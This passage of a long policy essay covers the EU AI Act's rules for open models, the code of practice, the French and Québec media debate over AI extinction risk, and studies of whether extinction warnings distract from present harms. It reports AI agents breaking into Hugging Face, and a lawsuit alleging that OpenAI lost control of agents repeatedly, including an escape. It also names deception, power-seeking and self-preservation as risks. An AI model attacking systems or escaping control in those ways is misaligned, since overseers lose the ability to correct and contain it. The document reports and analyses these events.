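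The joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, accepts that openness alone cannot make AI safe and that regulation is necessary. It objects that Parliament had written rules for companies with legal departments. For example, Parliament wanted developers to run a quality management system and keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI had been a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, so it was unclear who would have kept the documents.

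The signatories also gave an example of openness helping to explain a present harm. The photo application Lensa had produced sexualised pictures of women. It used Stable Diffusion, whose training images came from LAION's public dataset, so a reporter could search the dataset and find pictures that encouraged such output. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found suspected child sexual abuse images in the same dataset, and LAION withdrew it. The researchers could find the images because the dataset was public, but other people had already copied it and trained models on it.

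The signatories made five requests, and the final Act, which came into force in August 2024, met some of them.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | The Act describes the term in its introductory recitals but does not formally define it |
| Exempt developers who share open components in public repositories | Mostly granted, but general-purpose models keep some duties |
| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | The Commission set up an AI Office in 2024 |
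| Let researchers test systems in real-world conditions under the research exemption | Refused, although separate rules allow some supervised trials |
| Put fewer duties on small and non-commercial models and more on those above a threshold | Granted in part, with a threshold based on computing power |

The last request would have relaxed duties that matter to both sides of the dispute. Parliament had wanted every foundation model to meet standards of predictability and safety, and to be able to log its energy use. The signatories left both duties out of the minimum requirements they proposed for small, non-commercial models. They argued, correctly, that only the owner of the computers can measure energy accurately, but a duty to estimate it, as Luccioni had done for BLOOM, would have been practical for many volunteer projects.

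They also wrote that any successful open-source project needs detailed documentation, although many of the most popular models on Hugging Face had incomplete cards.

The match between the six organisations' requests and the law is weak evidence that they influenced it. Parliament had already included an open-source exemption when the organisations wrote, and they praised parts of it. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed self-regulation instead, with developers publishing model cards. France wanted to protect Mistral, which was lobbying for lighter rules. These three governments had far more power in the negotiations than Hugging Face did.

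### How the Act treats open models

The final text replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". A developer of such a model must normally do four things:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Open models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, the developer must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The recitals add that placing a model in an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it, which helps companies that run such repositories.

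The technical documentation includes the model's known or estimated energy consumption, so the exemption covers that as well. Developers who must record the figure only have to give it to regulators who ask, so the public may never see it. This falls well short of what Luccioni wants. The recitals also encourage Mitchell's model cards for open-source tools other than general-purpose models, but these are voluntary.

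The exemption ends if a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold that Hugging Face criticised in 2024. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six:

| Open model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated calculations | Share of threshold |
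|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |

BLOOM is well below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the basis of the model that alarmed investors and politicians before the Paris summit, is also below it because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. This supports Hugging Face's argument that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. However, the Commission can correct such cases by designating a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it may argue that the model is not dangerous.

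Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. This is harder for open models, because the developer does not control the copies. *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) quotes an expert who objected that open-source AI is incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. That objection goes too far for a model like BLOOM, but it is a serious one for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

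### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Hugging Face commented on all three drafts, including a separate response on systemic risks. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against those risks.

The chapter on transparency includes a form on which developers record where their training data came from, how they checked it for biases and how many megawatt-hours training used. For inference, they report the amount of computation but not the energy used, which is a large gap for popular services.

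The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people becoming unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and lists deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. Developers must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may not proceed if a model exceeds that limit, which each developer can propose for itself. Mitchell's Senate testimony included no such stopping rule.

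Both sides therefore got some of what they wanted, but the four dangers that developers must always assess are closer to Bengio's concerns than to Mitchell's. The first draft also included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but later drafts made assessing it optional. Developers must still consider risks to fundamental rights.

Bengio's position gave him a direct part in writing the code, while Hugging Face was one of many organisations that sent comments. The Act already required documentation of energy use, and its recitals mentioned problems of human control, so neither Bengio nor Hugging Face introduced these subjects.

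OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and can now demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or take the model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules do not yet fully cover many of the open models on Hugging Face.

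## The debate in French-language media

Luccioni criticised the extinction warnings in English, in WIRED and in a TED talk. In long interviews with a Québec newspaper in 2023 and a Swiss broadcaster in 2025, she talked about energy, waste and who makes the decisions about AI, and extinction did not come up.

### Luccioni in Québec and Switzerland

The feature in Le Devoir appeared in the year of the two open letters. Luccioni said that every AI model has an environmental cost, but that the main problem was the wish to build AI into everything. She doubted, for example, that anyone needs to talk to a smart refrigerator. She approved of some uses, and had worked on an application for Montréal's Insectarium that identifies insects from visitors' photographs. The word "extinction" appears only in a joke about joining Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, and tying herself to a tree.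 The feature was part of a supplement on climate research, so it is weak evidence that she was avoiding the subject of AI extinction risk.

Swissinfo's *AI giants accused of hiding environmental footprint*, a July 2025 interview translated from French, opens with a line from the physicist Stephen Hawking about a race between the power of technology and the wisdom of its users. Hawking had told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, but the interview moves straight to data centres. Luccioni said AI was growing faster than anyone could build solar panels and wind turbines, so companies often powered it with gas or coal. She compared asking a chatbot for a chemist's opening hours to switching on a stadium's floodlights to look for your keys.

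Her main complaint was secrecy. She cited her own study, which found that 84 per cent of requests in May 2025 went to models with no published environmental information. The study used traffic from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, so it leaves out people who use the ChatGPT application. The share for the general public is probably even higher.

Luccioni also told Swissinfo that generative AI uses 20 to 30 times as much energy as older kinds of AI to answer a factual question. An AFP interview from a 2024 Montréal conference, published by NDTV, had instead compared generative AI with a traditional search engine and put the figure at 30 times. Swissinfo considers even the claim of a tenfold gap between ChatGPT and a Google search dubious. Luccioni's published measurements are more reliable than the shortened versions in the press.

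She thought the most urgent step was to break up the big technology companies' monopolies, because a wider range of companies would encourage openness. Delangue also worries about concentrated power, but Google, Amazon and Nvidia had all invested in Hugging Face, so she was almost certainly speaking for herself.

Conference organisers evidently want to hear Luccioni speak about energy. According to Bustos Iliescu, in *AI and Climate Change*, she spoke on the main stage of the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva that July. Isarta's *Generative AI* reports that at C2 Montréal, a business conference, she complained that people hear about the carbon dioxide AI saves but rarely about how much it emits. Some French institutions also cite her. A 2025 report on AI and the environment from the French consultancy Sopra Steria lists the article she wrote with Gaël Varoquaux and Meredith Whittaker.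 A position paper for the Paris summit had already used the same article.

All of this shows that she influenced the environmental debate, but not that she changed what French speakers think about extinction. Testimony to a parliament would be a stronger sign of political influence, but there are few records of hearings in French, and the best-documented testimony by people from Hugging Face was in Washington. The Swiss evidence is limited to one interview and one international summit, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Switzerland.

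### Bengio and Mila in Montréal

Readers in Montréal also hear regularly from Bengio, who warned in Fortune (2025) that the race between companies could produce machines with "preservation goals" of their own. On 16 September 2026 he held a press conference in the city with Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, and Karsten Wildberger, his German counterpart. *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* (Van Dyk, 2026), a report on the new warnings by the Québec broadcaster Noovo, includes a photograph of the three men. The joint appearance is evidence that Bengio has access to power, though it does not mean that either minister accepts his forecasts.

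Valérie Pisano, the chief executive of Mila, Bengio's institute, takes a position between the two. She told a Montréal radio programme that people must take the risk of major failures seriously, particularly in financial systems and critical infrastructure, according to 98.5 FM's *Est-ce une réelle menace pour l'humanité?*. A banking collapse, for example, would be disastrous but would not cause human extinction. She blamed the American effort to create systems more capable than people, and called for regulation and transparency, above all for AI agents.

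Luccioni has also long asked for transparency, and Mila now works with her firm. The two sides in Montréal are former colleagues who disagree about priorities. They seem to be on much friendlier terms than Mitchell and the American laboratories are.

### Pistilli on agents

Pistilli took her doctorate in Paris and has appeared in French media, but there is little record of what she said there. On Bluesky, she mentioned a segment about the history of AI for *En société*, a programme on the television channel France 5. This shows that French producers wanted her as an expert, but not what she thinks about extinction risk.

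Pistilli stated her position more clearly in English, in a post on Hugging Face. She wrote that one of the hardest problems in AI safety is to protect people from harm without undermining their agency, and she thought chatbot safeguards can feel more paternalistic than supportive. Here she uses "safety" to mean how a company treats someone talking to its product today, whereas people who fear extinction usually mean keeping control of a very capable system.

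But she has also written about catastrophe. In February 2025 she, Mitchell, Luccioni and their colleague Avijit Ghosh published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They ranked systems by how much control people give up, from programs whose output decides nothing to agents that write and run their own code without supervision. They argued that the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and that developers should not build agents of the last kind. In an article for MIT Technology Review, the four recalled a night in 1980 when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the mistake by checking other warning systems.

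The example shows that Pistilli and her co-authors accept that software could help to cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. In their view, this would take only a machine that nobody can overrule, not a superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 17 months after the paper appeared, which makes it look well judged. It is less clear that companies will follow its advice, since agents save more labour when people have to watch them less. Hugging Face itself offers a free toolkit for building agents.

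### Wolf on scientific discovery

Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, doubts a different part of the case for extinction. He set out his view in March 2025 in *The Einstein AI Model*, an English-language essay responding to Amodei's prediction that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a few years. Wolf had been an excellent student and then, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He concluded that school rewards answering known questions, while great discoveries come from people who ask questions nobody else had thought of or doubt what everyone believes.

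He argued that language models resemble the excellent student. They fill in gaps between things people already know, and developers test them on hard questions with known answers. He feared the result would be "a country of yes-men on servers". He wanted tests of whether a model can challenge its own training data or propose a bold idea from a small hint.

Wolf's essay is about science, but it matters to the extinction dispute because many of the warnings depend on AI improving itself, which might stall if models cannot have new ideas. His argument is weaker for AI research than for physics, because much AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs, and a very good student can do all of that. According to Blanc (2026), in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer? (la suite)*, the columnist Jean-François Lisée pointed out in November 2026 that laboratories already give their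 models part of the work of designing the next generation. Christiano's claims about progress in mathematics don't refute Wolf, because a system can prove many theorems without having chosen the questions.

Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, described the July attack as a wake-up call and told BBC radio that attacks by AI would soon be among the most common kinds of cyberattack. He said most companies were unprepared and did not realise that the situation had changed. Developpez, a French site for programmers, reported the interview in *Hugging Face, la startup piratée par une IA rebelle*. His warning about AI agents is serious, but it concerns stolen data and broken systems rather than human extinction.

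### French groups that fear a catastrophe

The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a Paris nonprofit known as CeSIA, helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. More than 200 prominent signatories, including Bengio and Hinton, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do. The organisers' examples include an AI system copying itself without permission or controlling nuclear weapons, but also mass surveillance and impersonating people.

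Pause IA, the French branch of an international protest movement, wants governments to stop the development of more powerful general models until researchers can show that these models are safe.

CeSIA and Pause IA address their demands to governments and laboratories, so neither is replying directly to Luccioni or Pistilli. CeSIA's list still partly answers them, because it shows that people who fear a loss of control can campaign against surveillance in the same document. Pause IA's demand is harder to reconcile with Delangue's position, because a halt to larger models would apply to open developers too.

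### A study of Hugging Face's own harms

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the attack, Hugging Face faced criticism over a present harm on its own site. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, had tested nine popular image-editing tools on the site and found that seven would readily undress people in photographs. Its researchers made simple requests and did not try to bypass safeguards. Developpez reported the results in *73 % des requêtes sont à caractère sexuel*.

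AI Forensics also put decoy tools on the site, which recorded requests without producing any pictures. In seven days they received more than 1,000 prompts and images, 73 per cent of them sexual. Women made up 95 per cent of the people whom users tried to sexualise, and 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests concerned people who appeared to be children. The figures are good evidence that some people use Hugging Face to try to make sexual images of others, but they do not measure how people use the site as a whole. They also count requests rather than users, and somebody who got no picture may have tried again.

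These tools run on the site in small applications called Spaces. Unlike downloaded models, they stay under Hugging Face's control, so the company can inspect their inputs and outputs. Paul Bouchaud, the study's lead researcher, said that filtering these would be easy and that the platform had no safeguard of its own, leaving the decision to each developer. The criticism follows the ethics researchers' own reasoning about consent and documented harm, and it is harder for the company to dismiss than a forecast about superintelligence.

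### France in autumn 2026

In late August, French coverage of Hugging Face was about the company's independence. In *Pourquoi Nvidia veut dépenser 12,9 milliards de dollars pour Hugging Face*, published by the technology site Numerama, Imperatrice (2026) wrote that the purchase would give Nvidia control of a hub used by millions of developers. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, general news and opinion pages began to cover the risk of extinction from AI.

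Many French commentators asked who gained from the alarm. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, Thibault Prévost (2026), who writes for the media criticism site Arrêt sur images, called the coverage a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry. Blast's *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?* argues that "existential risk" is a deliberately vague phrase that attracts investors, lets the largest companies write the rules and makes people forget energy use and threatened jobs. This is close to Mitchell's argument, but calling the vagueness deliberate requires evidence of intent, which her version does not need.

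Fabrice Epelboin, who teaches the politics of social media, suspected an organised campaign. Epelboin (2026) suggested in *L’Humanité détruite par l’IA ?* that it aimed to influence regulation and protect closed American models from Chinese open ones. His theory would suit Hugging Face, which also opposes limits on open weights. But the fact that a company might benefit from a warning is not evidence that it arranged one.

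The philosopher Marianne Durano (2026) raised a different objection in *IApocalypse*, written for the Catholic site Aleteia. She said that extinction had already begun because people were having fewer children and expected robots to replace them. She quoted Jean-Louis Constanza, a co-founder of the French robotics company Wandercraft, who had told France Inter radio that countries without enough children would need machines to avoid mass poverty. A falling birth rate, which a society can reverse, is a different problem from a loss of control of AI.

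Some outlets examined the danger. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), an article from The Conversation, considers five scenarios, including engineered weapons and a nuclear war started by an algorithm. It suggests that the most credible danger may be that AI harms society through unemployment, disinformation and division. That danger resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe.

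### Québec in autumn 2026

The Québec debate became more urgent after Christiano's lectures in Toronto. Lisée, a former leader of the Parti Québécois, summarised them in Le Devoir on 18 November and called for an immediate moratorium on AI development. The same newspaper had earlier published Luccioni's doubts about talking refrigerators.

Two weeks earlier, Michelle Blanc, a Québec writer on digital technology, had argued in *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer?* (2026) that AI would probably not kill everyone. She wrote that extinction would require a truly autonomous intelligence, stable goals, the ability to act on a large scale in the physical world, and the failure of every safeguard at once. She considered malicious use, concentrated power and a gradual loss of control more pressing. Yet she noted that no engineer would build a bridge with a one in twenty chance of collapse, which is the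 median risk in the survey by Grace and colleagues. A gradual loss of control would itself be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

Lisée's column made Blanc look again. She was struck that Christiano's estimate for the next year had apparently risen from 4 per cent in September to about 10 per cent in November. But by her own account, he said in November that the risk was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Measured by ratio, 4 is also closer to 10 than to 1, so he may not have changed his mind. Blanc had better evidence in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, including an escape in September after it had strengthened its security. No court has yet tested those claims.

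A week later, the news agency Agence Science-Presse examined the percentages in its regular column on rumours. In *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* (2026), the agency notes that people in the industry had given figures of 0.1, 10 and even 100 per cent. It concludes, in Pieuvre's *Y a-t-il vraiment un risque que l'IA détruise l'humanité?* (2026), that AI's risks are real but that nobody can calculate a probability of extinction. This objection applies as much to Delangue's estimate as to the higher ones.

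The numbers had also become confused in translation. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, a copy of the column in the Toronto French-language newspaper L'Express, attributes to Coxon an estimate of a 10 per cent risk within ten years. Durano attributed the same percentage to him, but by the end of the decade, which would put the danger about six years earlier. The ten-year period matches the estimate from Hubinger, Coxon's former colleague.

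### Whether Hugging Face's researchers still had a voice

There is too little evidence to say how often French-language outlets quoted the company's researchers that autumn. Luccioni and Pistilli had left Hugging Face by then, so an interview with either would not have counted as one with a company researcher. Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026), a French panel on the warnings, had five contributors, none of whom worked at Hugging Face. I.A. Café's *Épisode 142- Enquête approfondie*, a Québec podcast about the July attack, asked whether the agents had formed a "Borg collective", after the hive of machines in *Star Trek*, or whether OpenAI just had a security problem. The episode lists OpenAI's report and outside investigations among its sources, but none of its contributors came from the company that the agents attacked.

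Merve Noyan, an engineer in Hugging Face's Paris office, did address the change in the debate, though in Spanish. She told the Argentine newspaper La Nación in October that the company had made the attack public so that people could discuss safety without catastrophism, and that it never wanted its disclosure to become an excuse to regulate AI or slow it down (*“La IA necesita más transparencia”, dice Merve Noyan*). Noyan, who said she holds stock options, was right that disclosure improved the discussion. But the company's founder had called the attack a wake-up call for the whole industry, and governments can reasonably respond to that with rules.

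## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Mitchell and Luccioni argue that warnings of extinction distract people from the damage AI already does. After reading about extinction, members of the public might worry less about biased software. Newspapers might run fewer stories about it, foundations might fund less research on it, or legislators might neglect it. Any of these could happen without the others, so a survey of the public cannot show what foundations or legislators do.

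Whether warnings of extinction drew attention from present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. Concern about bias, for example, may have grown since 2023 and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. Most of the evidence compares one period with another, so it can rule out a collapse in attention but not a smaller loss.

### The argument in steps

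Critics have made this complaint mostly in the press. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated it as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
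- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from dealing with the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

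They agree that investment soared in 2023, when funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it would have both attracted investors and made more people worry about extinction. They add that some of the new money could pay for work on current problems, but this argument is weak because companies don't have to spend it that way.

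Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already rich and powerful. Academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the May 2023 statement. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. The charge that executives want self-regulation fits Altman badly, since he asked Congress for compulsory licences in May 2023.

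The paper's evidence about the companies' public statements is thin. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". This shows that a company will respond to a present harm that embarrasses it. The paper also cites whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. It concludes that OpenAI would rather suppress discussion of every kind of harm than use extinction as a distraction. But a company could do both, by talking about distant dangers in public while keeping quiet about its own faults.

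The main evidence about politicians comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is weaker evidence now, because he signed a different bill on catastrophic risks in September 2025. Two weeks later he signed a bill on companion chatbots, so the legislature evidently had time for both subjects.

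Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because one cause can gain attention without another losing it. But they concede that talk of extinction could cause some distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing. The concession is significant because the ethics researchers' more careful complaint is only that extinction gets a disproportionate share of attention.

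The paper concludes that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That fairly describes the evidence available in early 2025, but an unsupported claim can still be true. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The formal version of the argument leaves out its most plausible part, that people and institutions can attend to only so much at once. Three of its four effects concern who benefits from the warnings. A critic could give up all three and still argue that legislators have too little time for everything.

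### What people think after reading the warnings

The best evidence about individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient pattern afterwards.

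The experiment divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short introduction. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in participants' answers would reflect the subject and not the writing.

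Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
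| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and anyone who tests that many will probably find a few apparent effects by luck.

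The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

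In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P-value was just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lower ratings did not recur in the larger third experiment. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference, so any fall was probably small. But the third experiment was not an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

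*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified. People answered after reading five headlines, whereas real news coverage goes on for months. They could also rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. Participants in the first two experiments were also asked to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI. These are better tests of priorities, but the published analysis concentrates on the ratings.

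Extinction warnings may have had little effect on the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the messages are about personal subjects, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public action. If so, those campaigns are unlikely to have drawn many people away from other causes. The study dates from November 2025, ten months before Coxon's resignation.

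The experiments don't show how institutions behave. An official may be as worried about bias as ever but have only one afternoon for a committee hearing on AI, so time spent on extinction leaves less for bias. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to see software as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open how talk of extinction affects policy agendas, funding and regulation.

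### Press coverage and public interest

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reports that English-language media covered the extinction warnings heavily in 2023. But a newspaper can print more about extinction without printing less about bias, especially when interest in AI as a whole is growing. Showing that the warnings drew attention from present harms would require counting both kinds of story.

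Swoboda and colleagues rely instead on an online analysis from late 2023, whose author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who fear extinction. The analysis uses evidence from laws, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. The author considers each kind of evidence weak on its own but thinks that together they give some reason to doubt the distraction claim.

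The searches and followers measure public interest, not press coverage. People searched for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" more often after the warnings of spring 2023. The author also estimated how searches about extinction affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. More interest in extinction was associated with slightly more interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, but with less interest in copyright and slightly less in "AI ethics". These estimates assume that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

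On Twitter, critics of the extinction framing gained followers at least as fast after the warnings as before, and Bender's follower count jumped around then. Reporters who cover a dramatic warning often look for someone to dispute it, so the warnings may have made their critics better known. But a larger audience would not help Bender's cause much if people followed her only for her views on extinction.

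The complaint returned with the warnings of autumn 2026. In an opinion article for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against AI's existing harms, citing widespread opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. The timing could suit the companies, but her examples also count against the distraction claim, because both movements grew during three years in which extinction was a familiar subject. These examples cannot show what happened after the new warnings.

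### Funding

The grants in the 2023 analysis come from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of research on AI's present harms. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms but set no timetable.

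These figures make a sudden loss of funding in 2023 unlikely. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have chosen to support both groups before the extinction statement appeared. The figures also cover only two foundations and end almost three years before the warnings of autumn 2026.

Whether extinction research takes money from work on present harms also depends on who funds it. Much of the funding for extinction research has come from donors such as Open Philanthropy, which chose the cause because they thought the risk was large. Without that cause, they might have funded work on pandemics rather than DAIR. Displacement is more likely in government research budgets, where the same officials fund both studies of bias and tests for dangerous abilities, but the foundation grants are not evidence about those budgets.

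### Laws and official agendas

By the end of 2023, governments were discussing the risk of extinction from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament. American policymakers still addressed present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

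Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A better example of action on a present harm is the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed and Trump signed that May, two years after the extinction statement. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

International summits better support the ethics researchers' case, because time on a programme is limited. At Bletchley in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk concerned dangers related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The British organisers explained that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work. According to *How could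 the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Defenders of the summit compare it with climate conferences, which concentrate on global warming even though air pollution also kills people. The 2023 analysis expresses doubt about this comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so perhaps environmentalists ought to complain more about the attention climate change receives. Rich countries had also begun to control air pollution before they took up climate change. Governments have made less progress on biased software, so the history of environmentalism is not very reassuring about whether present harms from AI will get enough attention.

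Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, think governments can overlook well-documented harms even if the public still cares about them. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks and harms of large AI models and sorted them into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to the environment. They say the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process (the G7's talks on AI) gave priority to speculative catastrophes instead, and they call this difference from the research a "visibility gap".

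Some harms are easy to miss because they build up from many small effects, as pollution does. A biased answer from a chatbot may seem trivial to the person who receives it, but millions of them can reinforce a prejudice across a whole society. Whatever opinion polls show, an official who looks for a single large disaster will miss harms like these.

However, the researchers measured only one side of the gap, because they counted papers on harms but not the time or text that the two processes gave to each subject. The Bletchley declaration does briefly mention bias, privacy and fairness. The researchers also blame the gap on private interests and geopolitics. If they are right, removing extinction from the agenda might only have made room for economic competition, which is largely what AlgorithmWatch complained of after the Paris summit.

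The European code of practice is a more specific example, because its drafters made it optional to assess discrimination but kept it compulsory to assess loss of control. However, the AI Act has separate rules against discrimination in areas such as hiring, so the drafters may have thought the subject belonged there.

The most recent figures on government documents are in Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 American federal documents about AI, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders, with activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They counted how many mentioned each risk and how many described detailed measures against it. These are some of the results:

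| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

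Extinction does not dominate federal policy. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI that pursues its own goals, the danger most closely tied to an AI takeover. The category of dangerous capabilities is much larger, but it includes help for human criminals and weapon-makers.

Environmental harm, Luccioni's subject, is also poorly covered, with detailed measures in only two documents. It is hard to blame this on fear of a takeover, which received little attention itself. Hung and colleagues suggest that governments avoid subjects on which the people affected find it hard to agree. A dispute over who should bear the burdens of a data centre is a good example.

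The count treats a minor proposal and a major executive order as equal, and leaves out general laws on discrimination or pollution that also apply to AI. A language model classified the documents, and MIT, whose researchers set up the classification, found that such models tend to overstate how much documents cover. The figures also combine all six years, about half of them before the 2023 warnings, so they cannot show whether attention to any harm fell afterwards.

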